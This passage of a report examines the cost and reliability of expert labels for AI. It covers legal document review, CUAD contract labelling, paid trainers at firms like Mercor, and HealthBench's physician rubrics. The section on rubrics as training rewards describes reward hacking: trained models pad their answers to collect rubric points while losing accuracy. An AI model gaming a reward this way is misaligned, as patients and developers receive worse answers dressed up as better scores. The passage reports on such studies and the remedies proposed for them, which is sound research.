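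Their classifier also agreed with the expert slightly more often than the junior reviewers did, even though it was trained on those reviewers' labels. As with the retinal photographs, scattered mistakes in the training labels seem to have done little harm. But the difference depends on only 73 responsive documents.

### A check that missed a third of the documents

The junior reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, and their own quality check did not reveal this. According to Cameron, they took a standard sample of the documents that the process had set aside and estimated recall at 100%, when the true figure was 64%. This kind of elusion test covers only documents that the software has left unread, so it can't detect a responsive document that a person has read and wrongly rejected. The wrongly rejected document also goes back to the software as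 a bad example.

The remedy is to sample the whole collection, including the documents people have already read. In the same journal issue as Keeling and colleagues' article, *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues recommends this for any review that mixes methods. It suggests two checks for generative AI. Before the full run, lawyers test the prompt on about 1,000 random documents, which the person who writes the prompt should not see. At the end, qualified reviewers label a new sample without knowing how the process classified each document, then calculate precision, elusion and recall.

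Ahmadia and colleagues would then adjudicate the conflicts between these reviewers and the software by showing them to the reviewers, who could change their minds. Every change would be logged. The Redgrave researchers did something similar when they showed their expert the tool's reasoning on documents he had rejected. Of 151 close calls, he changed ten to responsive and six to borderline. If those ten changes were right, he had missed at least 12% of the responsive documents the first time. But Cameron points out that the reasoning may just have been persuasive. No second expert checked the changes, and nobody tested whether the tool's reasoning could also lead him to reverse correct decisions. Lawyers who follow this protocol would do well to report recall both before and after the conflicts are settled.

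### What it costs and what courts have said

The price per document of generative review is hard to establish. Relativity sells its tool by subscription with an allowance of "units", and declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how large the allowance is or what extra use costs. Review times are clearer. The 24 reviewers in the opioid test spent between one and a half and two minutes on each document. Keeling put the generative tool's speed at about two documents a second, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field*. At that rate, it would review Verizon's 1.6 million items in just over nine days.

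The 18 hours in the opioid test did not include time for people to read the documents the tool selected. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 10,000. If a firm wanted people to read those before handing them over, they would need another 250 to 330 hours at the team's pace. The tool would still save a lot of time, but the ratio of hours without it to hours with it would be closer to four to one than sixty to one. Keeling and colleagues add that arguments with the other side over an unfamiliar method could, for now, make the new tool more expensive than the older software.

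Such arguments are likely because the law is unsettled. In January 2026 the law firm Winston & Strawn reported in *Guardrails Before Greenlights* that it had found no authority declaring it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents are responsive. The few related rulings mostly concerned other matters, such as lawyers' duty to verify what AI produces. The Sedona Conference issued a draft primer on generative AI in discovery in 2025. Lawyers who use these tools can argue by analogy with *Rio Tinto*, and their best support is a well-run sample from the case itself.

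### Why sampling works here, and where it fails

Sampling works unusually well for document review. A case contains thousands of broadly similar decisions about the same request, so lawyers can learn a good deal about the rest from a random sample. They can check the sample before they hand anything over, and if the results are poor, they can change the prompt or read more documents. One missed email rarely decides a case, and a party can usually produce it late. A wrongly renewed prescription, by contrast, may harm the patient before anyone samples it.

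The opposing party also has a strong reason to look for gaps. Ahmadia and colleagues note that if it brings good evidence that a review was poor, a court may order the party that did the review to reveal how it worked or to do more. But the opposing party sees only the documents it receives. It may notice a missing reply in an email chain, but has little chance of noticing that a whole subject is absent.

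Samples also become much less informative when responsive documents are rare. In the opioid test, a sample of 1,000 documents contained 73 responsive ones, which was only enough to place the team's recall between 52% and 75%. Cormack and Grossman report that the median share of responsive documents across the 2009 TREC requests was 0.6%. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about six responsive documents, and missing one would lower measured recall by about 17 percentage points. Recall also counts every document equally, so a review can find 95% of the responsive documents and still miss the one memo that proves the fraud.

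Privilege is harder still, because the client can't fully undo even one disclosure of a lawyer's advice to the other side, and a court may decide that the client has lost the right to keep that advice secret. *To Redact, or not to Redact* (2026) tests language models on a related task, finding sentences that reveal US government officials' confidential deliberations. It prioritises recall because missing a sensitive passage does more harm than hiding too much. The earlier classifiers it uses for comparison found at best 78% of such sentences in the easiest batch of documents and 60% in the hardest. A lawyer could learn from a sample that the software misses a fifth of the privileged passages, but not which ones, so someone would still have to read the documents before they went out.

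## What an expert's hours cost: contract labels and paid AI trainers

Lawyers can check a document review by reading a sample, but the maker of a labelled dataset has to pay someone to judge every item. The makers of the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), a legal dataset, published enough detail to work out what it cost. AI developers now buy expert work on a much larger scale through companies that hire out doctors, lawyers and other professionals by the hour.

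### The cost of CUAD

A contract can run to more than a hundred pages, but a lawyer reviewing it mostly looks for a few important clauses, such as one that leaves a company's liability unlimited. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset for training software to find these clauses. It contains 510 contracts of 25 types, taken from companies' public filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Annotators marked 13,101 passages, covering 41 kinds of clause.

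Law students did most of the labelling for the Atticus Project, a non-profit organisation of legal experts. Each student trained for 70 to 100 hours, with workshops led by experienced lawyers, and then followed a rulebook of more than 100 pages. Three more annotators verified every label, and experienced lawyers checked the quality.

Hendrycks and colleagues valued the labelling of 9,283 pages of contracts at over $2 million. They assumed that people read each page at least four times, taking 5 to 10 minutes each time, at $500 an hour.

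| | At 5 minutes a page | At 10 minutes a page |
|---|---|---|
| Page readings (9,283 × 4) | 37,132 | 37,132 |
| Hours | 3,094 | 6,189 |
| Cost at $500 an hour | $1.55 million | $3.09 million |

CUAD describes its $2 million estimate as conservative, but the lower end of its assumptions gives only $1.55 million. Reaching $2 million requires about six and a half minutes a page. The hourly rate is also debatable, because large US law firms typically billed clients $500 to $900 an hour, while law students cost much less to hire. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the students' training, which for 20 students would have taken 1,400 to 2,000 hours. The $2 million is roughly what a company might have paid a large law firm for the same reading, and probably far more than the Atticus Project spent.

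At seven and a half minutes a page, each marked passage costs about $177. The cost is so high because around 90% of a typical contract has nothing to mark, but someone still has to read that part.

The labels were still inconsistent after four readings. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of tests for software that handles legal language, left CUAD out. It explains that the annotators had sometimes marked only a party's name and sometimes a whole phrase around it, and that every model scored very low. Having a second person label some contracts without seeing the first labels would have shown how often two annotators chose different text.

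### How well models find clauses

In 2021, the best model Hendrycks and colleagues tested, DeBERTa-xlarge, had 44.0% precision when they set it to find 80% of the clauses. A lawyer using it would have read about five wrong passages for every four right ones. When they set it to find 90%, precision fell to 17.8%.

When the researchers gave one model ten times as many labelled contracts, its score rose from 27.6% to 42.6% on a measure that combines precision and recall. Further pretraining on a large collection of unlabelled contracts added less than three percentage points. The model had already learned general English, so the unlabelled contracts may have taught it little that was useful for this task.

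These scores are a poor guide to current models. A lawyer can now describe a clause to a large language model in a sentence instead of training it on thousands of examples. CUAD is now used to test such models. *ContractEval* (2025) uses it to check whether they can find the relevant clause, and includes questions for which the contract has none. The Redgrave lawyers' test of document review gives a rough idea of the progress. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had 84% recall and 85% precision. That task was easier in one respect, because the model judged whole documents and did not have to mark exact passages. But models have improved considerably since then, and developers probably no longer need thousands of expert labels to train software for ordinary clause-finding.

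Hendrycks and colleagues distinguished this work from "counseling", in which an experienced lawyer explains what a clause means for a particular client's business and how much risk to accept. Highlighting text can't capture that advice because no passage in the contract contains it. Counseling is closer to the judgment that AI developers now pay professionals to put into rubrics.

### How experts get the work and what they produce

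Mercor, in San Francisco, is one of the largest companies in this market. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, then changed course when AI developers asked for professionals who could write training data. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as customers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced that investors had invested another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Mercor's competitors include Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake, a job-search company for students and graduates.

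The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a 2026 feature in The Verge. Applicants to Mercor answer an AI interviewer's questions about their CVs on camera. Those who get an offer sign a contract, pass through a background check and install monitoring software. They also sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Many workers never learn which AI company they are working for.

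In a typical assignment, the expert writes a realistic chatbot prompt, an ideal answer and a rubric, which together can take several hours. Other workers review the rubric or use it to grade models' answers. On some projects, experts also write out the reasoning behind the ideal answer. On the most elaborate projects, teams of lawyers or bankers invent a company and produce a hundred or more documents for it, which another team uses to set harder tasks.

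Customers often want only prompts that their current model gets wrong. They order a batch, train on it, see whether the model improves, and then ask for more, change the instructions or stop. This explains much of the instability workers complain about.

It can also make the work inconsistent. CUAD's annotators had a long rulebook, but professionals told Dzieza that inexperienced managers at Mercor gave them contradictory instructions. One worker who asked for guidance got a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment." Experts who have to guess what a customer wants will guess differently, and confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much they agree.

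### Advertised and typical pay

In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, physicists in one speciality up to $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

These are the top rates for particular openings. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, a job board that collects listings, gives each company's median advertised rate. The table shows the highest and lowest of these medians on December 4, 2026.

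| Field | Highest median per hour | Lowest median per hour | Companies compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Some of the gap comes from where the companies hire, and some probably comes from seniority. But large differences remain among jobs open to US residents. For law, medicine and finance combined, Surge's median was $300 and Volga Partners' was $24. The AITraining.jobs home page lists a median of $50 for all AI training work.

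Figures for what people actually earn are harder to find. Mercor's contractors averaged $85 an hour in late 2025, according to Data Phoenix. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* gives an average of $110 for October 2026 but doesn't name its source. Both averages cover all kinds of contractors, so a doctor or lawyer may well earn more.

Contractors' earnings depend on their hours as much as their rates. Data Phoenix also reported that Mercor was paying more than $1.5 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors. At $85 an hour, that buys about 17,600 hours a day, or 35 minutes for each person. The average contractor therefore seems to have had about four paid hours a week, which is at most a side job. Some work much more, such as a hospital paediatrician in San Francisco, mentioned by Bloomberg Law, who puts in ten hours a week.

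Rates can also fall once a project is under way. Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed said that demands grew while pay and time limits shrank. One retail expert saw the target time for a task drop from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Some workers met their targets by switching off the monitoring software and working unpaid. Someone who needs eight hours for a task but records three and a half effectively earns 44% of the advertised rate.

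### Labels that experts write with AI

The same retail expert also used chatbots to keep up. Her job was to write requests that would defeat an AI model, and she asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to word them. She then asked a different chatbot to check whether the result sounded machine-written and, if so, to make it sound more human.

Data companies forbid AI-written work because they sell human expertise. Their employees told Dzieza that they constantly struggle to keep it out. Monitoring software is meant to help, but she had switched it off. Shorter deadlines also make cheating more tempting, so a company that gives its experts less time may get less of their judgment.

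The damage depends on how the customer uses the work. If an expert lets a chatbot write a rubric and barely reads it, the rubric may omit things that AI models tend to overlook, and a model that overlooks them will still get full marks. The Thai eye-screening study had a similar weakness, because it counted an error as correct when the software and the human grader both made it. In training, such a rubric could also reward the model for its existing habits.

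When developers openly have a model draft rubrics for experts to correct, they know where the text came from and can measure how much the experts change. It is worse when experts secretly use a chatbot, because that also undermines the checks on their work. If two supposedly independent experts have both consulted the same chatbot, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

### Cancelled projects, lawsuits and leaks

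Dzieza interviewed a former journalist he calls Katya. Mercor paused her first project after she had worked on it for two days, and cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. On another Mercor project, about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. Mercor had told them the work would last until the end of the year, but it ended the project in November 2025 and then invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour.

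Workers also object to the monitoring. The software records what they do on their computers to the second, and the company can deduct time it classes as unproductive. Data companies say they need the monitoring to count hours accurately and stop cheating. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

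Three class actions filed within six months accuse Mercor of treating workers as independent contractors while controlling them like employees. Contractors get no overtime pay, paid leave or unemployment benefits. Surge and Scale have faced similar suits, and Scale was settling.

Lower-paid workers have complained too, including data labellers in Kenya who used Scale's Remotasks platform. The company told AFP that it had closed accounts for breaches of its rules and had paid workers for all completed tasks. Anthropic, a customer of Surge, said it requires pay of at least $16 an hour for labellers, and OpenAI said it has strict rules on fair pay and safety for its subcontractors. But $16 an hour, which Mercor also offered for the video-tagging job, was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*,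 reports that Sama, a data-labelling company, is closing down.

The companies also hold sensitive information, including recorded interviews with workers, background checks on them, and the prompts and rubrics that show what an AI developer is trying to improve. Katherine Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that workers were suing Mercor for collecting and exposing their personal data. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor also lost its business with Meta because of a breach. Doctors and lawyers have an extra reason for caution because a task based on a real case could reveal a patient's or client's secrets.

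Many professionals are uneasy about the purpose of the work. An Emmy-winning documentary maker told a colleague, "I'm being handed a shovel and told to dig my own grave." Others enjoy it, and some of Mercor's contractors told Advisor Perspectives that the pay is excellent. Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge will grow as models become more capable. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he and the uneasy professionals could both be right, because total demand for experts can rise even as some specialities are no longer needed.

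A linguist Dzieza interviewed had written rubrics for a year. In late 2025 the models began to answer even his questions about obscure theories and Indigenous languages. He went from submitting three or four rubrics a week to one at most, and then the project ended.

### A budget for 5,000 items

Suppose a developer wants 5,000 medical items, each with a prompt, an ideal answer and a rubric, similar to those OpenAI hired physicians to write for HealthBench, its test of medical chatbots. One expert needs four hours to write an item. The developer could accept that item as written, pay two more experts to check it for an hour each, or have three experts each write a complete version independently and then spend an hour together agreeing on a final one.

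The table prices these options at the median for all AI training work ($50 an hour), Mercor's reported average ($110) and the highest median for medicine ($180).

| | Hours | At $50 | At $110 | At $180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 20,000 | $1.0 million | $2.2 million | $3.6 million |
| One writer and two checkers | 30,000 | $1.5 million | $3.3 million | $5.4 million |
| Three independent writers | 75,000 | $3.75 million | $8.25 million | $13.5 million |

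The budget excludes the marketplace's fee and the cost of rejected items. If reviewers reject a fifth of the items, experts have to write 6,250 to get 5,000 accepted ones. The budget also covers only writing, not the additional time needed to mark models' answers, although a model grader may do that cheaply.

In Google's work on retinal photographs, careful labels mattered most on the images that the researchers used to measure and tune their software, which suggests spending the extra hours there. If the developer here used three independent writers for a test set of 500 items and one writer for each of the 4,500 training items, the total would be 25,500 hours, or $2.8 million at $110 an hour. That is 28% more than using one expert throughout and about a third of the cost of using three for everything. The single writers could all make the same mistakes, so the developer would still want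 to check a sample of the training items.

### Money or specialists

The largest AI developers can easily afford such a dataset. Sacra, an investment research company, reports that Mercor's customers spent $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 70% more than in the whole of 2025. The version with one writer and two checkers would cost $3.3 million, about half a percent of that six-month spending.

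There is also no general shortage of educated people who want the work. Mercor says it has over five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. Even if all the $614 million had gone to contractors at $85 an hour, it would have paid for only about 7,000 people working full-time. Katya applied for dozens of projects and got three. Mercor could also cut pay on the video-tagging job by nearly a quarter and still have thousands of people willing to do it.

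If 100 doctors each gave ten hours a week alongside demanding jobs, they could supply the 30,000 hours for the version with two checkers in 30 weeks. If the subject were so specialised that the developer could find only 20 suitable doctors, the work would take 150 weeks, or almost three years. Higher pay might persuade them to do more, but some of the extra time would come out of their work with patients.

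Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* is only weak evidence of this shortage. It finds that current tests of AI agents cover five of seven legal occupations but only 12 of 89 in its healthcare practitioner category. But the same tests barely cover legal secretaries and court clerks, and there is no reason to think these workers are harder to hire than lawyers. Coverage is higher for occupations with larger total wages, which suggests that test makers choose the biggest markets first. The map includes only 29 sets of tests, and Mercor sells the data that would fill the gaps.

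Hospitals, universities and non-profits are likely to run out of money first. At Mercor's reported average rate, the readings behind CUAD would cost about $340,000 to $680,000, which is much less than $2 million but still a lot for a research grant. Leading AI developers are probably limited more by the number of suitable specialists and the difficulty of making sure that they did the work themselves. This limit will tighten if models keep improving, because fewer people can write a question that a better model still gets wrong. Each usable question also takes longer to write. When the linguist's output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one, each usable rubric took at least three times as long.

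Datasets are also a one-off expense, whereas supervising a system in use costs money every day. In the earlier example, checking a tenth of a system's million daily decisions took 5,000 expert hours a day. At $110 an hour, that is $550,000 a day, or about $200 million a year. The checking would also take more than a quarter of the hours Mercor was buying from its 30,000 contractors in late 2025.

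## Physicians writing the marking criteria: HealthBench

A physician has to write a rubric only once, and an AI model can then use it to mark any number of answers. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI models handle conversations about health, works this way. OpenAI released it in May 2025 with a paper by Arora, Wei and colleagues. For the test, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for marking replies in 5,000 conversations.

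Most of the conversations are synthetic. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical AI tests, explains that language models generated them from physicians' lists and OpenAI filtered them for realism before physicians wrote the rubrics. Others came from people who tried to make a model fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

The conversations cover seven themes. The two largest are global health and responding under uncertainty, each with just over a fifth of the total. In the global health conversations, a reply must suit the care available locally. About a tenth of all conversations concern emergencies. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria and accuracy for 33%. The rest are about responding to context, communicating clearly and following instructions.

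### From rubric to score

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to an open-source version of the test, illustrates the scoring with a question from a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar, and she asks what she should know.

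The grader checks the reply against one criterion at a time. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available, here 22. The table shows the guide's example reply and two worse versions of it.

| Criterion | Points | Example reply | With an invented fact | With an invented fact, ignoring needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | +5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
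| Gives safety monitoring instructions | +7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | +6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Tells her to ask a professional about doses | +4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| **Score** | | 100% | 64% | 36% |

A single reply can score below zero, but the final average over all conversations has a minimum of zero. The reply with the invented fact loses eight points for it but still scores 64%, because points for good content offset the penalty, even though a physician might reasonably consider the whole reply unsafe.

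### Checking the grader against physicians

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks the replies. To check its marking, OpenAI had physicians mark replies against 34 shared criteria. Several physicians had validated these criteria, which cover critical behaviour such as sending emergencies to hospital. In total, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 pairs of a reply and a criterion.

GPT-4.1 seems to agree with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. Its macro F1 against the physicians was 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports 0.707 from a repeat of the check on 3,000 cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians' macro F1 against one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that trains open medical models, puts the physicians' overall figure at 0.672.

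That standard isn't very high. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would have a macro F1 of about 0.44. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and nearly all cases had just two markers, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.37. They disagreed most about whether a reply should have asked for more information (30.0% of cases), compared with 25.8% for emergency referrals and 19.2% for hedging, which means expressing the right amount of doubt.

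Little of this disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in judgments to differences between physicians, and 15.8% to the criteria. Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out something relevant or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where neither was true. Fuller scenarios might therefore be easier to mark, but real patients also leave out relevant information. No physician marked the same case twice, so we don't know how much of the disagreement comes from individuals changing their minds, as Google's ophthalmologists did.

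The check also covers only the shared criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* used 3,474 of the conversations, and 85% of the criteria for those conversations each applied to only one of them. GPT-4.1 may mark answers better or worse on these criteria than on the shared ones.

Changing the grader also changes the score, so scores are comparable only if the same grader produced them. OpenAI reported 0.60 for its o3 model, but Inspect Evals got about 0.51 on a sample of 250 conversations with the cheaper GPT-4o mini as grader.

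### How physicians scored

OpenAI also had physicians write replies, some from scratch and some by improving a model's answer.

| Author of the reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 0.13 |
| Physicians improving answers from September 2024 models | 0.31 |
| Physicians improving answers from April 2025 models | 0.48 |
| April 2025 models alone | 0.49 |

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the physicians' edits improved the answers of the 2024 models, but seven months later the edits no longer made a measurable difference.

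The physicians could score as low as 0.13 without giving bad advice, because so many criteria reward completeness. A physician who tells a patient in two sentences to go to hospital may be right and still lose most of the points. OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally answer patients in long chat messages.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) later compared models with physicians without using rubric scores. Physicians wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these with models' replies, reviewing 3,500 replies in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, above the physicians on every quality it assessed, including accuracy, and found that the model missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI ran this study on its own product, and the panel may have liked the chatbot's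 fuller style. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that the models lead only because of how HealthBench counts points.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues at OpenAI published HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians. It has 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), another medical benchmark. The cases cover patient-care consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research.

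At least three physicians adjudicated each case, according to *HealthBench Professional* (2026), OpenMFM's review of the paper. About a third of the cases come from red teaming, in which physicians looked for the models' weaknesses. OpenAI also included the hardest conversations 3.5 times as often as they would otherwise have appeared.

The new test deducts 1.47 points, on a scale of 100, for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so an answer of 5,000 characters loses about 8.8 points. Without this deduction, a model could raise its score by adding material that might meet more criteria.

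OpenAI again compared the models with physicians, this time specialists in the relevant field with unlimited time and web access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

| Author of the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
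| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot with extra tools such as medical literature search, beat the physicians by 15 points. GPT-5.4 alone beat them by four, and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched them. The Decoder notes that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, and that it's unclear how much of the product's 11-point lead over GPT-5.4 reflects a real clinical advantage. But choosing cases that models found hard probably made the comparison less favourable to them.

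By July 2026 the best score had risen to 60.5, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the record is probably higher now. LLM Reference warns that OpenAI and Anthropic score the test differently, so their published results aren't comparable. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected its HealthBench results for GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

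On the original HealthBench, OpenAI reported scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o, 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, the same models scored 0%, 31.6% and 46.2%.

### Rubrics as training rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rubric marks as the reward. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a grader marked them against that prompt's rubric, and training made answers like the highest-marked ones more likely.

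In one experiment, researchers trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The table compares several ways of using the material.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader gives a mark from 1 to 10, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader gives a mark from 1 to 10 by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
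| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model wrote from good reference answers, but the model's rubrics did worse when it had no reference answers. Expert knowledge seems to have helped whether it came as a rubric or as a reference answer, so a developer might save time by asking physicians to write or approve an answer and having a model turn it into a rubric.

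However, Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the grader in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what that grader accepts.

Reusing rubrics saves physicians a lot of marking time. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), each training run had 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, for a total of 153,600 answers. A physician who spent one minute on each would need 2,560 hours, and would have to start again for the next model.

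*ClinAlign* (2026) reuses physicians' corrections on new questions. Rubrics drafted by a model raised one HealthBench score from 40.6 to 46.9, and rubrics that physicians had revised raised it to 51.0. The researchers then extracted general principles from the revisions and used them to generate new rubrics, which did equally well, at 51.1. Adding more questions raised the score to 52.9, and physicians did not have to revise a rubric for each one.

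### Models that learn the list

Reward hacking is when a model learns to collect points without giving better answers. To look for it, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used three leading AI models as judges to compare a medical model's answers before and after training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they saw no rubric.

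On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics explain much of this pattern, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something and under 9% depended on whether it was correct or avoided a fault. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are better balanced, but 76% of their weight still rewards an answer for containing something.

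A weak grader makes the problem worse. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the criteria that a model was newly marked as meeting. With GPT-4o mini as the training grader, the share that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common grading mistake was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. But the preference for the untrained model's answers appeared even with the stronger grader, so better marking alone doesn't solve the problem.

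*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical rubrics and found a similar decline on criteria that physicians had written. The model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the shared criteria, which were kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at the usual HealthBench score would have thought the model had improved. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both shared criteria for the case, one of which was that advice to seek care not be buried in text.

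The researchers blame the way rubrics add up points. A reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care, and is much easier to produce. The researchers tested this by editing the untrained model's answers and marking them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

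Shortening the answers was not enough to fix this. When the researchers halved the length limit in training, answers became 42% shorter, but the score on the shared criteria was still only 27.1. Grouping related criteria, and giving points only when an answer met a whole group and avoided a stated failure, raised the score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. These results are a reason to doubt that HealthBench Professional's length deduction alone would make its rubrics safe to train on.

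Training the same model to imitate example answers worked better than the rubric reward. The model scored 66.3 on the shared criteria and higher on HealthBench overall, but it got worse at medical exam questions. Imitation came last in the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues. The quality of the example answers may explain why the two results differ, so a developer should probably try both methods before paying for thousands of rubrics.

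These studies used small models, mostly trained on AI-written rubrics, and AI models judged the results. They don't show that the largest developers' models have the same fault. OpenAI's panel of physicians preferred GPT-5.5 Instant to older models, which suggests that OpenAI has avoided a decline this severe. The panel's judgment is useful partly because it doesn't depend on the rubrics. Developers who train on rubrics need a check like this, by physicians or at least with criteria not used in training.

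Researchers have proposed several other remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the list keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) is designed to find and repair defects in rubrics before training begins.

### Missing, wrong and outdated criteria

A rubric can't penalise a harm that nobody thought to list. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, recommending a risky and unnecessary test hardly changed the reward, because no criterion penalised it. Good content is also easier to list than all the ways an answer could go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write criteria for common pitfalls, but removing those criteria made no difference to the trained model's score. They suggest that anticipating the most important mistakes often takes human intuition and medical knowledge. Physicians' time may therefore be better spent writing criteria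 that penalise mistakes than listing facts a good answer should contain.

Some criteria are also wrong. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a competing benchmark, objects that HealthBench's criteria are not formally linked to medical evidence, and that physicians set the points without explaining why one item matters more than another. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI's neglect of treatment outcomes, later compared HealthBench Professional's criteria with clinical guidelines. It found that the guidelines supported 881 (89%) of the 985 criteria about medicine, contradicted 28 and did not cover another 67.

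This is a fairly good result for the physicians, although support for a criterion doesn't show that it carries the right number of points. The count of 28 contradictions is rough, because an AI model did most of the classification and its estimated error rate of up to 3% is as high as the share of contradictions it found. A physician may also have had a good reason to depart from a guideline.

A wrong criterion does more damage the more widely it applies. An error in one conversation's rubric affects only that conversation, and scattered errors may do little harm in training, as with the retinal photographs. But in the conversations that *Does the Citation Matter?* used, each shared criterion appeared about 180 times on average, so a mistake in one would reward the same bad behaviour repeatedly.

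Model-written rubrics can repeat an error even more widely. Gunjal and colleagues intended their pitfalls to describe good behaviour, such as avoiding misinformation, so an answer would earn points for meeting them. But one pitfall in their published example, about treating a patient whose blood is too acidic, begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". If the grader treated it like the others, an answer would earn points for leaving out the warning. A physician would probably notice this at once, but the dataset has more than 20,000 pitfalls to check.

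Criteria also become outdated when guidelines change, and a rubric continues to reward the old advice until someone edits it. Linking each criterion to a guideline passage, as *Position* did, would make outdated criteria easier to find. *GAPS* generates its rubrics from guidelines automatically, which should make them easier to update, but any mistakes in the guidelines would carry over into the rubrics.

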